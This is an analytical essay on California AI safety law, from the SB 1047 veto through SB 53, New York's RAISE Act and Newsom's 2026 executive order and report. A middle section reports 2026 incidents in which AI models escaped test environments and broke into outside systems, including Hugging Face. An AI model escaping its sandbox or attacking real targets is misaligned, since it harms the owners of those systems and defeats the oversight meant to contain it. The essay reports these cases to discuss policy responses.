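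Companies changed their positions more than senators did. Anthropic, which had never quite endorsed SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 in early September. Its co-founder Jack Clark praised the bill for avoiding "prescriptive technical mandates", The Hill reported. Meta had fought SB 1047, but after Newsom signed SB 53 it called the law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Meta's main complaint in 2024 had been about responsibility for what other people did with its models. SB 53 did not impose that responsibility, so Meta's change of position is consistent with the complaint having been sincere. However, praising a law that has already passed commits a company to little, so the statement is weak evidence of support.

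OpenAI did not endorse the bill. It wrote to Newsom that the state should treat companies meeting federal or European standards as complying with its own rules. Industry Insider — California presents the letter as a warning about SB 53, while *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*, a republished news story, notes that the letter did not name the bill. OpenAI got a small part of what it wanted, since a developer can meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule if the Office of Emergency Services has approved that rule.

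The trade associations stayed opposed. The Senate's analysis lists eight opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, against 48 supporters, among them the California Democratic Party and the state's labour federation. It also prints a letter from the Chamber of Progress objecting to SB 53's "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", which was not in the September text. Some of SB 1047's opponents had also mistakenly attacked an outdated draft.

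Andreessen Horowitz also objected to SB 53, although its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, conceded that the law included "thoughtful provisions" for start-ups. McCune complained that it regulated how companies develop the technology, Lima-Strong reported in *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. He also told Reuters that the biggest danger was the precedent of states taking the lead. The firm had once warned of prison, kill switches and ruinous liability. SB 53 threatened none of these, but the firm opposed it anyway, which suggests that no state law on developing frontier models would have satisfied the firm.

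### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version resembled SB 1047 and would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for their models.

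Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, waited for most of the year while technology companies lobbied against the bill. She then proposed replacing nearly all of it with language based on SB 53. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it in the next session, and Hochul did so on 19 December 2025. The agreed version dropped the ban on risky releases, adopted California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

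The San Francisco Public Press counted 455 lines in New York's amendment, more than twice the length of the law it was replacing, and found large sections of SB 53 in it nearly word for word. It called the two laws almost indistinguishable in their effect, which slightly overstates the similarity. New York's legislators kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days. They also obtained a new oversight office that large developers must fund. The office could matter more than the wording, because a state with dedicated staff is more likely to notice a missing report.

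The California and New York legislatures both passed bills that barred developers from releasing dangerous models, and neither governor would accept that ban. This is some evidence that Newsom's refusal did not depend only on his own donors or ambitions. But the two refusals weren't fully independent, because Hochul based New York's law on California's and would have had a stronger one to copy if Newsom had signed a stronger bill.

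### Washington and the new political funds

In 2024, OpenAI and others had argued that regulation should be left to the federal government. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop the states without first setting a federal standard. The budget bill that passed the House in May would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. CPO Magazine reports the vote but mistakenly describes the measure as a block on federal regulation. Senators' support for state AI laws was weaker than the margin suggests, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate in the Senate, also voted to remove it once he had lost. The vote left California free to act, and the Legislature passed SB 53 ten weeks later.

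President Donald Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The department set up a task force for this on 9 January 2026. Under the order, states with onerous laws could also lose some federal broadband money. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the administration had to win in court or hope that a state would decide the money mattered more than its law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

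The industry also started preparing for elections. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Meta announced its own fund that month for state elections in California. In November, Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who had introduced the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

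The funds could make supporting AI regulation riskier for legislators. A member who voted for SB 1047 risked annoying some companies, but a legislator who wrote a similar bill could now expect a well-funded opposing campaign. The funds did not visibly deter California's Assembly, which passed SB 53 with 59 votes a few weeks after they appeared. However, that bill was mild, and the funds had not yet been involved in an election.

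### Why Newsom signed this one

SB 53 helps sort out the competing explanations for the 2024 veto. If Newsom had mainly objected to the compute threshold, or had wanted rules based on how people use AI, he should have disliked SB 53 as well. If he had vetoed SB 1047 to hurt Wiener, he would hardly have signed Wiener's next bill. Signing SB 53 makes the most sense if he had worried about the state's economy and wanted more time. It fits the donor explanation nearly as well, since SB 53 dropped most of what the largest companies had fought.

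The milder text was probably necessary, but Newsom may have had other reasons to sign. The bill followed a report he had commissioned, so signing it completed his own project, while a second veto would have meant disowning his experts. Li had been the most prominent academic opponent of SB 1047, but she and her co-leads said the new law moved towards their principles. Their statement appears in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), where Wiener also thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". In 2024 Wiener had complained that the governor's office never engaged with his office.

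The sponsors had also learned from their defeat. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described SB 53 as a "watered-down bill" written to avoid "spooking industry critics". The main developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, some since before the 2024 veto, so a law requiring them added little burden. The evidence of danger had also grown stronger since the veto. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, so a Democratic governor with national ambitions could now present an AI law as filling a gap left by a Republican administration. The signing alone does not show how much each of these circumstances contributed.

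The signature was not very surprising either. Newsom vetoed only 13.4% of the bills that reached him in 2025, and a bill based on his own report, which his staff had helped to revise, should have had a better chance than average. The concessions made before the signature are more informative, though it is uncertain whether Newsom required all of them. He never had to decide on the July version, which included audits and a $10 million penalty. He might have signed that too, in which case Wiener gave up more than he needed to.

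In 2024 Newsom rejected a duty of care, annual audits and large penalties as a package, and in 2025 he accepted published frameworks and small fines. Neither decision showed how he would have treated the measures in between individually. He answered that question for audits in September 2026, when he signed two bills setting standards for them (MLex, *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits*, 2026).

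## How incidents in 2026 changed the governor's position

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and data sets. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

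SB 53 had been in force since January, but it did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the incident below the law's reporting threshold. The law covers loss of control only if it hurts or kills someone, and its clause on deceptive models excludes incidents during testing.

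Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill. He was probably right about reporting. SB 1047 required a report when an event had demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. OpenAI could have argued that an intrusion at one company did not raise the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage. But a model that escapes its enclosure and attacks a real target has shown two of the abilities it would need for a serious cyberattack, and a cautious lawyer would have advised the company to report the intrusion.

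It is much less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in. Yearly audits would have started in January 2026, but an auditor might not have examined OpenAI's test environments by July. OpenAI would have written its own safety protocol, and even a careful company can misconfigure a computer. The gap in SB 53 came from Wiener's own late amendments to that bill, not directly from the veto.

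### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 22 August, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, both linked the request to the Hugging Face break-in of the month before. Constantin also described SB 53 as a law that OpenAI had opposed, which is slightly too strong. OpenAI had declined to endorse the bill, but its 2025 letter to Newsom did not name the bill.

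Even so, OpenAI's position had changed considerably. Two years earlier, Kwon had written that only the federal government should regulate frontier models, and now the company was asking a state to regulate them more. Its reasons may have been partly defensive. After the break-in, new rules were likely whatever OpenAI did, and a company that asks for a rule has a better chance of helping to write it. A wider reporting duty would also expose its competitors' accidents.

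The change in the governor's position had limits. A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. *2028 Democrats like Newsom and Pritzker lean in on AI safety* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic backed that bill, while OpenAI backed a narrower version.

### Two laws on auditing and an order

In the second week of September, Newsom signed two bills on the independent assessment of AI systems. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI models and systems for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

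As the governor's office describes them, the two laws regulate AI audit firms but do not require frontier developers to hire one. SB 1047 would have required audits first and set the state's binding rules for them later. The new order is slower, but a registry with standards should help audit firms get established before the state relies on them.

Curi noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the bills, OpenAI after changing its position that week. Newsom therefore risked little by signing them.

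Public alarm was growing at the same time. In early September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill all humans", and some of his former colleagues agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development, and several other industry leaders endorsed the idea. Newsom told Politico that he might call a special session of the Legislature.

On 18 September he issued an executive order. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that it gave the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services until 16 November to recommend changes in state law on four subjects:

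- outside safety evaluators at AI companies
- independent verification of the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires
- a kill switch
- reporting of "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as the recent hackings

The order also told state agencies to implement SB 813 and AB 1405 faster, but it did not require anything of developers. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* noted that the order called for advice about a shutoff but did not yet require one.

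On 23 September, Newsom named four advisers to help carry out his AI executive order (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). They were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and legal design; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the federal AI Safety Institute. The proposals they were to consider included placing independent evaluators inside the companies.

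The new panel included none of the three experts Newsom had chosen after the 2024 veto. That earlier group took almost nine months to produce its final report, while the 2026 report came out 61 days after the order. Two months is enough time to draft policy, but not to carry out the "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI capabilities that Newsom had found missing from SB 1047.

### The report of 18 November

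*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out the main recommendations of the Government Operations Agency's 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*.

The state would set minimum safety standards that every AI company must follow. A company could no longer comply by writing itself an undemanding framework, as it can under SB 53. The standards would also let officials prescribe safety requirements, a role Anthropic had opposed giving them in July 2024.

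Independent testers would check models during training, during development and after deployment. A check made only before public release would have missed the summer's break-ins, which happened while the companies were still testing. The harder problem is giving outside testers access to the systems a company protects most closely, because every extra person with access makes the weights a little easier to steal.

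Companies would have to develop protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and someone outside the company would have to verify that the protocols work. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters story, led with this power. The state cannot respond to a break-in it doesn't know about, so the shutdown power depends on the report's other proposal, wider incident reporting.

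In recursive self-improvement, an AI model designs the next model without human input, and that model designs another. If each model is better at designing models than the last, progress could become too fast for people to follow or check. Under the report's proposals, the state could cap the development and use of such systems, and companies would have to disclose how far they have automated their own research.

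The report proposes a standby power to impose a cap. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, welcomed what he called a ban on recursive self-improvement, in Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But the report states, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." AI Special Session's *Newsom*, the web page of a grassroots campaign, quotes that sentence to disagree with it. According to the campaign, the state could act once automated research created a material risk of catastrophe. The campaign wants a cap now, arguing that it may be too late by the time the danger is clear.

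A cap imposed today would restrict research that may be harmless, and there is no agreed way to measure the degree of automation. A standby power requires officials to recognise a dangerous acceleration while it is happening, using information that the companies supply, and then to act within days or weeks against some of the state's richest employers.

### What is law and what is only proposed

The following table compares the vetoed bill, California law as it stood in early December 2026, and the November recommendations.

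| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Law in December 2026 | Recommended in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Company writes its own protocol and must take reasonable care | Company writes its own framework and must follow it | State sets minimum standards for all AI companies |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Standards for auditors and verifiers, but no duty to hire one | Compulsory testing during training, development and deployment |
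| Ability to shut down a model | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required | Required, with outside verification |
| Shutdown ordered by the state | Only by going to court | None | Immediate order in an emergency |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, if the risk of critical harm rose | Loss of control counts only if someone is hurt | Wider, to include loss of control |
| AI that builds its successors | No specific rule | No specific rule | Standby power to impose a cap |
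| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Allowed | Not among the listed recommendations |

Only the third column is legally binding. No California law requires a frontier developer to have a kill switch, undergo an audit or tell the state about a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required outside checks, the ability to shut a model down and broader incident reporting. The November report goes further than the bill on standards, emergency orders and recursive self-improvement.

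Liability is the main thing still missing. The recommendations listed by the governor's office include nothing like SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, and they omit its rules for cloud companies. If a developer met every state standard and its model still caused a disaster, victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, as they do now.

### Newsom runs out of time

Newsom's term ends in January 2027. Voters elected Xavier Becerra, a Democrat and former California attorney general and US health secretary, to succeed him. They also elected Wiener to Congress, so Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Newsom, who vetoed it, will both have left state office when the Legislature takes up the November report.

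The ordinary session had ended, so to act before leaving office Newsom had to use his existing powers or call a special session. Newsroom America reported that AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing frontier AI, had asked him to do one or the other. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, also wanted him and the Legislature to act immediately. In late November, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026), Newsom said he was "ready to go" but needed legislative leaders to agree first.

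A special session can bring a law into effect sooner. Under California's constitution, an ordinary bill passed in the 2027 regular session would usually take effect on 1 January 2028, while a bill passed in a special session takes effect on the 91st day after that session ends. Either kind can take effect at once if two thirds of each house vote for it as an urgency measure. Because AI systems are changing within months, having a law in effect half a year or more sooner makes a considerable difference.

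On 1 December, Newsom said at a Politico event in San Francisco that he would issue another executive order the following week. Wolffe reported this for CalMatters in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (2026), and Lost Coast Outpost reprinted the story the next morning as *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). The order would let agencies do administrative work early so they could carry out new AI laws as soon as the Legislature passed them. It would create no new legal duties. By 5 December, Newsom had not issued it.

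Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, but he did not name them. Lost Coast Outpost identifies two likely candidates. McNerney has proposed safety standards and compulsory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development. Becker announced his on 20 October, four weeks before the report came out, without waiting for the governor. In 2024, legislation on the subject had depended heavily on one San Francisco senator with an unusual interest in it. Several legislators now want to carry such a bill. This is better evidence that the Legislature is receptive than the votes for SB 1047 were, because writing a bill takes more commitment than voting for a colleague's.

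The members elected in November were due to be sworn in on 7 December, and Newsom conceded that "Governor Becerra" was more likely than he was to call a special session, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Newsom to Fast-Track AI Safety Rules as California Transition Looms* (2026). When a reporter asked whether the planned order was meant to influence his successor, Newsom bristled and said he was doing his job.

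Becerra has called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly with the Legislature on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". This covers most of the report's recommendations but omits a cap on recursive self-improvement, the most novel of them and probably the one developers would resist most. A governor-elect risks little by making such a pledge in November, but it gives legislators a public indication of what the governor would do, which they lacked when they voted on SB 1047 in August 2024.

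Wiener is moving to Congress, which many of his opponents said should have handled the issue. But a federal law would need President Trump's signature, and Kuang reported in September that Trump was still set on speeding up AI development and had called the talk of a slowdown a "conspiracy".

### Charges of inconsistency

Kuang described the September order as a "change of tune" that revived parts of the vetoed bill. This accurately describes the measures, but whether Newsom contradicted his reasons for the veto depends on which reason one considers.

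He never objected to a kill switch in his veto message, so he can ask for one now without contradicting it. His complaint that SB 1047 ignored small models even fits the new report, which proposes minimum standards for all AI companies and not just the largest. (Small companies had fought SB 1047 for fear that it would reach them. These standards would, though they might ask much less of a start-up than of OpenAI.)

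Newsom's 2024 objection about how people use AI is hard to reconcile with the November report. He faulted SB 1047 for applying strict rules to a model whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. Under the report's proposal, outsiders would test models during training, before anyone uses them. Newsom could argue that models have since become dangerous enough for their use to matter less, and the break-ins would support that argument.

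Months before the break-ins, the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, accused Newsom of inconsistency over an earlier executive order, N-5-26, which he signed about 18 months after the veto. The order told two state departments to design certifications for companies that want to sell AI to the state. The companies would have to describe their policies on matters such as "harmful bias" and "human autonomy", which the order did not define. The institute complained that a tool for summarising meeting notes would face the same test as one for predicting crime. It also complained that Newsom had demanded evidence and context in 2024 but now supplied neither, and pointed out that SB 1047, unlike the order, had gone through hearings and votes.

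The criticism of the undefined terms is fair. The comparison with SB 1047 is weaker, because a company that dislikes a customer's conditions can decline to sell to it, whereas no company could have opted out of SB 1047 and kept training covered models in California. The complaint about process does not apply to the November report, because its main proposals need the Legislature's approval. Still, the order's date shows that Newsom was willing to set loosely defined conditions for AI companies before the summer's incidents gave him new evidence.

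### What the reversal implies about the veto

Newsom's defenders can argue that the veto and the 2026 order reflect the same policy, because he wanted evidence in 2024 and got it in 2026. At Dreamforce he had tried to separate demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones, and a break-in at a real company is demonstrable. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, said that previously hypothetical risks had become "serious, documented concerns". Models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and had entered outside databases without permission. Governments face what the report calls an evidence dilemma, because acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected.

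The argument is strongest for the proposals on containment, shutdown and incident reporting, which directly address the break-ins. It is weaker for the cap on recursive self-improvement, since hacking a website is not evidence that a model can design its successor. Newsom had also already received considerable evidence in the June 2025 report by his own experts, and he responded by signing a transparency law.

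The governor's policy of gathering evidence first did not produce the evidence that changed his position. Ziosi describes SB 53 as a way to resolve the dilemma by making companies disclose what they know. But the state's reporting system did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, and the public learned of the 2026 incidents because the companies chose to reveal them.

Public mood explains the timing better. Newsom issued the order about two months after the break-in but within three weeks of the resignation at Anthropic, and Kuang attributes the order to growing public alarm. The public already supported regulation in 2024, but there was no sign then that voters cared enough to punish a veto. If fear of AI made them care that much in 2026, a governor who followed public opinion closely would have acted as Newsom did in both years, without changing his mind about any provision.

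Newsom's presidential ambitions may also have influenced the order. Curi called him a presumptive presidential candidate and grouped the order with moves by his rivals. That same week, former Vice President Kamala Harris called for slowing down advanced AI, and Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois promoted his state's bill, which requires a yearly outside report on whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. Newsom attacked Trump at length in his announcements, and he asked Congress to adopt California's plan as a national minimum. However, observers had already used his presidential hopes to explain the veto, suggesting that he did not want to anger technology donors. Because the same ambition could have favoured a veto in 2024 and a kill switch in 2026, it is a poor guide to what he thought of SB 1047.

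The companies' change of position deserves at least as much weight as the incidents. Newsom most likely vetoed SB 1047 because he feared for the state's largest industry and preferred to wait. By September 2026 he had much less reason for that fear. OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the two audit bills, and OpenAI had told lawmakers that it was building automated shutdown capabilities. Curi observed that California had come to fill the gap left by the federal government while remaining largely aligned with the developers it regulates. Newsom could now support audits and a kill switch with little risk of driving companies away or displeasing donors, so his reversal is no better than SB 53 as evidence of which concern mattered more to him.

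No bill that the largest developers opposed reached Newsom in 2026, so his willingness to sign one was not tested. The bills he signed that September had OpenAI's and Anthropic's support, and the measures most likely to draw opposition appeared in a report published less than seven weeks before he was due to leave office. He has still not signed a frontier AI law that OpenAI, Google and Meta all openly opposed, as they did SB 1047. If they oppose the state standards or the cap in 2027, Becerra will have to decide whether to approve them.

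## Which lessons needed the campaign

People on both sides began publishing their lessons as soon as Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and most wanted to know what to do next. Anyone thinking of running a similar campaign would also want to know how many of those lessons people could have learned beforehand, at lower cost and without making enemies.

### What people concluded afterwards

Teri Olle, whose organisation had co-sponsored the bill, said in a California State Senate press release that the veto demonstrated "the enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Transformer emphasised that OpenAI, Google and Meta had fought a bill that would have made their own promises to governments binding.

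Dean Ball, who had opposed the bill, thought it tried to do too much. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published the day after the veto, he pointed out that the rules for data centres would have been a major issue on their own, yet hardly anyone had discussed them. He suggested splitting the bill and trying audits, whistleblower protection or transparency separately. He also warned supporters against a "revenge arc", in which they would ally with unions and anti-disinformation campaigners to push for something much broader.

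Kohler and Klaus drew four lessons. Each side should say how much harm it expects and how much slower development it would accept. Future bills should keep the principle of letting companies innovate while checking what they do. The debate should start from the fact that developers already owe a duty of care under ordinary negligence law. Some ideas that attracted little attention, such as yearly audits, should be tried again. They also thought that the perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language in the first version had helped make the bill a target for criticism.

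In the American Enterprise Institute article *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*, Bailey (2024) welcomed the veto but also counted the debate as a gain, because it showed that policymakers were starting to pay attention to AI. A year later, in an interview with two law professors on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Wiener described SB 1047 as a liability law and said, "That didn't fly" (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025).

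ANZSOG's *Beyond policy accidents* (2023) separates failures of politics, of process and of the programme itself. SB 1047 got through the legislative process but failed politically. Its programme never took effect, so the campaign produced no evidence on whether audits or shutdown plans make AI safer. In *Fostering Policy Learning*, May (1999) distinguishes instrumental learning, which is roughly learning what works, from social learning, which is roughly learning what people want. The campaign could teach only what people want. *Revisiting the study of policy failures* (2016) argues that success and failure are not inherent attributes of a policy, and observers of SB 1047 judged its veto differently. Olle saw a lost opportunity, while Bailey thought the veto might lead to better rules.

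### A guard against hindsight

Almost any outcome looks predictable in hindsight. A lesson should therefore count as available before the campaign only if the evidence for it was published before Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024 and pointed clearly in one direction at the time. Newsom's record on technology bills was public by then, but it didn't clearly indicate what he would do with SB 1047, because he had signed some and vetoed others.

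Forecasts made after the veto are a useful check on how much anyone had learned. At the start of 2025, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, predicted that lawmakers would concentrate on broad consumer protection bills like Colorado's. Those bills failed to gain traction, and Colorado delayed its own law. The revenge arc that Ball feared did not happen in 2025 either, since Wiener's next bill was narrower. Ball did better in the summer of 2025, when he told Transformer that he was roughly 75% confident SB 53 would become law by the end of September. Since even professionals who had watched the whole fight made mixed forecasts, a strategist in the winter of 2023 would hardly have done better.

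The table places eight lessons according to the cheapest way of learning each.

| Lesson | Cheapest way to learn it | Confidence in the placement |
|---|---|---|
| A veto would be final | Existing record | High |
| Companies that ask for regulation may fight a particular bill | Existing record | High |
| Voters would approve, but few would vote on the issue | Polls | High |
| Exempting small developers would not satisfy open-source groups | Interviews | Fairly high |
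| Liability would attract the most opposition | Soundings and legal review | Moderate |
| The Legislature would pass a bill that the largest developers opposed | Live bill | Fairly high |
| Who would bargain, and how large the fight would become | Live bill | High |
| How strong a bill Newsom would have signed | Still unknown | High |

### Lessons already in the record

The governor's power to stop the bill was well known, and the Legislature had long since stopped overriding vetoes. Newsom seldom vetoed bills, but his veto rate was a poor measure of how much he could demand, and a strategist who relied on it might have underrated his power. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004) explains why. In its simplest model, a legislature knows exactly what the executive will accept and passes only bills that meet that standard, so the power to veto changes the laws even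 though no vetoes occur. Newsom's record could not show whether he would sign this particular bill.

In the interview, Wiener sounded surprised by the companies' opposition. He recalled that their chief executives had promised in Washington and Seoul to do safety testing. When he tried to put that promise into law, he said, "now they all hate that". OpenAI's lobbying in Europe had already shown publicly in 2023 that a company might resist such a law. But that one case wasn't enough to predict what each company would do, and Anthropic was an exception to Wiener's "all".

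### Lessons that polls and interviews could have supplied

Polls could have revealed the shallow support for the bill, as AIPI's survey of Californians in October 2023 largely did.

Interviews would have been the best way to learn where open-source groups stood, because published views were divided. Jeremy Howard had opposed rules for models, and Open Future had supported them. A few conversations with people who build on Meta's models would have revealed that they feared losing the large models they downloaded for free, a concern that no exemption for small companies could address.

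They would also have shown that a bad first impression of a bill can last for months. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who had written about SB 1047, discussed it five days after the veto in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). He said he had read the bill as basically banning open-source models and asked whether its kill switch had that effect. Ball, a critic of the bill, told him that the drafters had removed that requirement for open models more than three months earlier. Ball still doubted that much more capable open models could coexist with the bill, so he would have disagreed with it even if a clearer draft had prevented the misunderstanding.

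It is harder to say whether the lesson about liability needed the campaign. Ball wrote that liability was the only major provision to get significant public debate, and a year later the Carnegie Endowment listed it among the main criticisms, along with the shutdown requirement and the rules for cloud companies. But a lawyer reading the February draft for an AI company would very probably have objected to the perjury clause, the phrase "reasonable assurance" and penalties before any harm, and Wiener could have paid a law firm for that review before he introduced the bill.

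Wiener's experience is good evidence against this placement, though, because he did ask for reactions early. By his account in *Scaling Laws*, he texted a link to his 2023 outline to investors and senior technology people, including both likely supporters and likely critics, and "you could hear a pin drop". He then circulated a draft of SB 1047 to several people who later opposed it, and some did not reply while others told him it looked reasonable. His memory is imperfect, since he also recalled support in the polls as close to 80%, when the poll that both sides designed found 62%. But he has identified a problem that any plan for soundings must address, which is that busy people do not study a bill they expect to die.

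He might have learned more by asking each company's lawyers to rank five clauses by how hard they would fight each one. An executive can answer a draft and a friendly question in one line, but the lawyers would have had to read the text. Some would still have refused, or exaggerated their objections to get a weaker bill, so the placement deserves only moderate confidence.

Liability lost the bill the most support among companies, but Newsom did not mention it in his veto message. He may have cared about it as much as the companies did, or he may have cared more about the audits or the bill's total burden.

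### Lessons that needed a live bill

Public voting records already showed that wide margins are normal in Sacramento, so a strategist could have known in advance not to read much into them. CalMatters also reported that members who vote against their party can be punished. Bill Essayli, the Republican Assembly member, recalled that Democrats briefly took a committee assignment from Jasmeet Bains in 2023, after she cast the party's only vote against Newsom's bill on petrol prices. (Bains later voted against SB 1047 too.) Her experience helps explain why so few Democrats vote against their party.

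The campaign established that the bill could reach the floor and that the Legislature would pass the amended version over the objections of Google, Meta, OpenAI and several members of Congress. Nobody could have known this without asking for the votes. Most bills that fail do so before a floor vote and out of public view. KQED's *California Lawmakers Quietly Sideline Bills in Secretive Suspense Process* describes how hard it can be for the public to learn who killed a bill, or why, although the governor's policy team will know. A private survey of legislators in January 2024 would not have shown whether the bill would pass, because they could not have said how they would respond to a request that Nancy Pelosi had not yet made.

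The size of the fight was just as hard to foresee. Wiener expected "a typical tech regulation bill", with some opposition and negotiation. He remembers about three months of near silence after he introduced the bill, and Ball also dates the start of the real argument to May. Wiener has a motive for calling the reaction unforeseeable, since otherwise he failed to prepare for it. Ball, who had no such motive, also said that the politics had developed in a way he did not expect.

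The European fight gave good reason to expect late opposition, but no sign that a venture capital firm would lead the public campaign against the bill or that federal politicians would join in. Ball said he knew of no federal policymaker who had spoken up for the bill.

The live bill also made companies write down their terms, which they had no reason to do for an outline. Anthropic's July letter was specific enough for Wiener to turn parts of it into amendments. Kevin Frazier, the other professor on the podcast, thought that a few large developers had gained too much influence over the text in this way, and that legislators needed more independent experts. The bargaining also showed Wiener only what Anthropic would accept, which may differ from what a good law requires.

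### What is still unknown

Rozenshtein said people could read the veto message "a million times" without learning why Newsom vetoed the bill. Olle attributed the veto to industry power, and Ball attributed it to an overambitious text. A veto would be expected under either explanation. Newsom later signed SB 53, a much weaker law, so the strongest bill he would have accepted in those years was somewhere between SB 53 and SB 1047.

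It is also unknown how many legislators would have voted for SB 1047 if the governor could not have vetoed it. A survey might help, but members have little reason to admit that they relied on the governor to stop a bill they voted for.

In mid-September 2024, during the campaign, OpenAI released its o1 models, which improve their answers by using more computing power while responding to a question. Ball said on the podcast that they were the most capable models available by the usual tests, yet they did not appear large enough to fall under SB 1047. This supports Newsom's complaint about measuring danger by the size of a training run. But OpenAI would presumably have released the models even without the bill, so this lesson did not need the campaign.

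### What a veto reveals

Political scientists have studied how much a legislature learns when an executive rejects its bill. Cameron and McCarty represent policy as a point on a line. In one of their examples, the current law is at 0 and the legislature wants 1. The executive accepts any bill that is closer to his ideal point than the current law is. A strict executive with an ideal point of 0.25 would accept any bill up to 0.5, while a flexible one at 0.6 would accept any bill up to 1. The legislature does not know which executive it faces.

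If the legislature has only one attempt, asking for 1 is worthwhile when it thinks the chance of a strict executive is at most 50%. The possibility of a second attempt raises that threshold. If a veto has a 60% chance of ending the matter for good, the legislature should ask for 1 first as long as it puts the chance of a strict executive at no more than 1/1.6, or 62.5%.

The flexible executive can play this game too. If he signs at once, he ends up with a law 0.4 away from his ideal. If he vetoes and the legislature returns with 0.5, the law is only 0.1 away, but if it gives up, he is stuck with the current law, 0.6 away. With a probability *p* that the legislature gives up, waiting is better for him when

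0.1 × (1 − *p*) + 0.6 × *p* < 0.4

which means when *p* is below 0.6. A governor who is fairly sure that the author will try again can therefore veto a bill he prefers to no bill at all. Wiener was a persistent author and Californian lawmakers often return with a revised bill, so Newsom had reason to expect another. His veto is weaker evidence of strong opposition than it would be if SB 1047 had been the only chance to act.

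The theory only partly fits what happened in California. It predicts concessions in the second bill, and SB 53 contained many. But it also predicts smaller concessions on more important bills, and Wiener gave up most of what had made SB 1047 controversial. Representing a bill as a point on a single line is also crude, because it can't describe a governor who wants stricter audits but weaker liability.

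Cameron and McCarty's review also explains why private talks with an executive reveal only a limited amount. An executive who talks to legislators before they write a bill can exaggerate his objections without penalty. In the model of veto threats the review describes, his words can at most distinguish someone who would happily sign the legislature's favourite bill from everyone else, because all the others make the same threat. Newsom's staff could have told Wiener that the governor fully supported the bill, but a warning from them would not have revealed how much Wiener had to give up.

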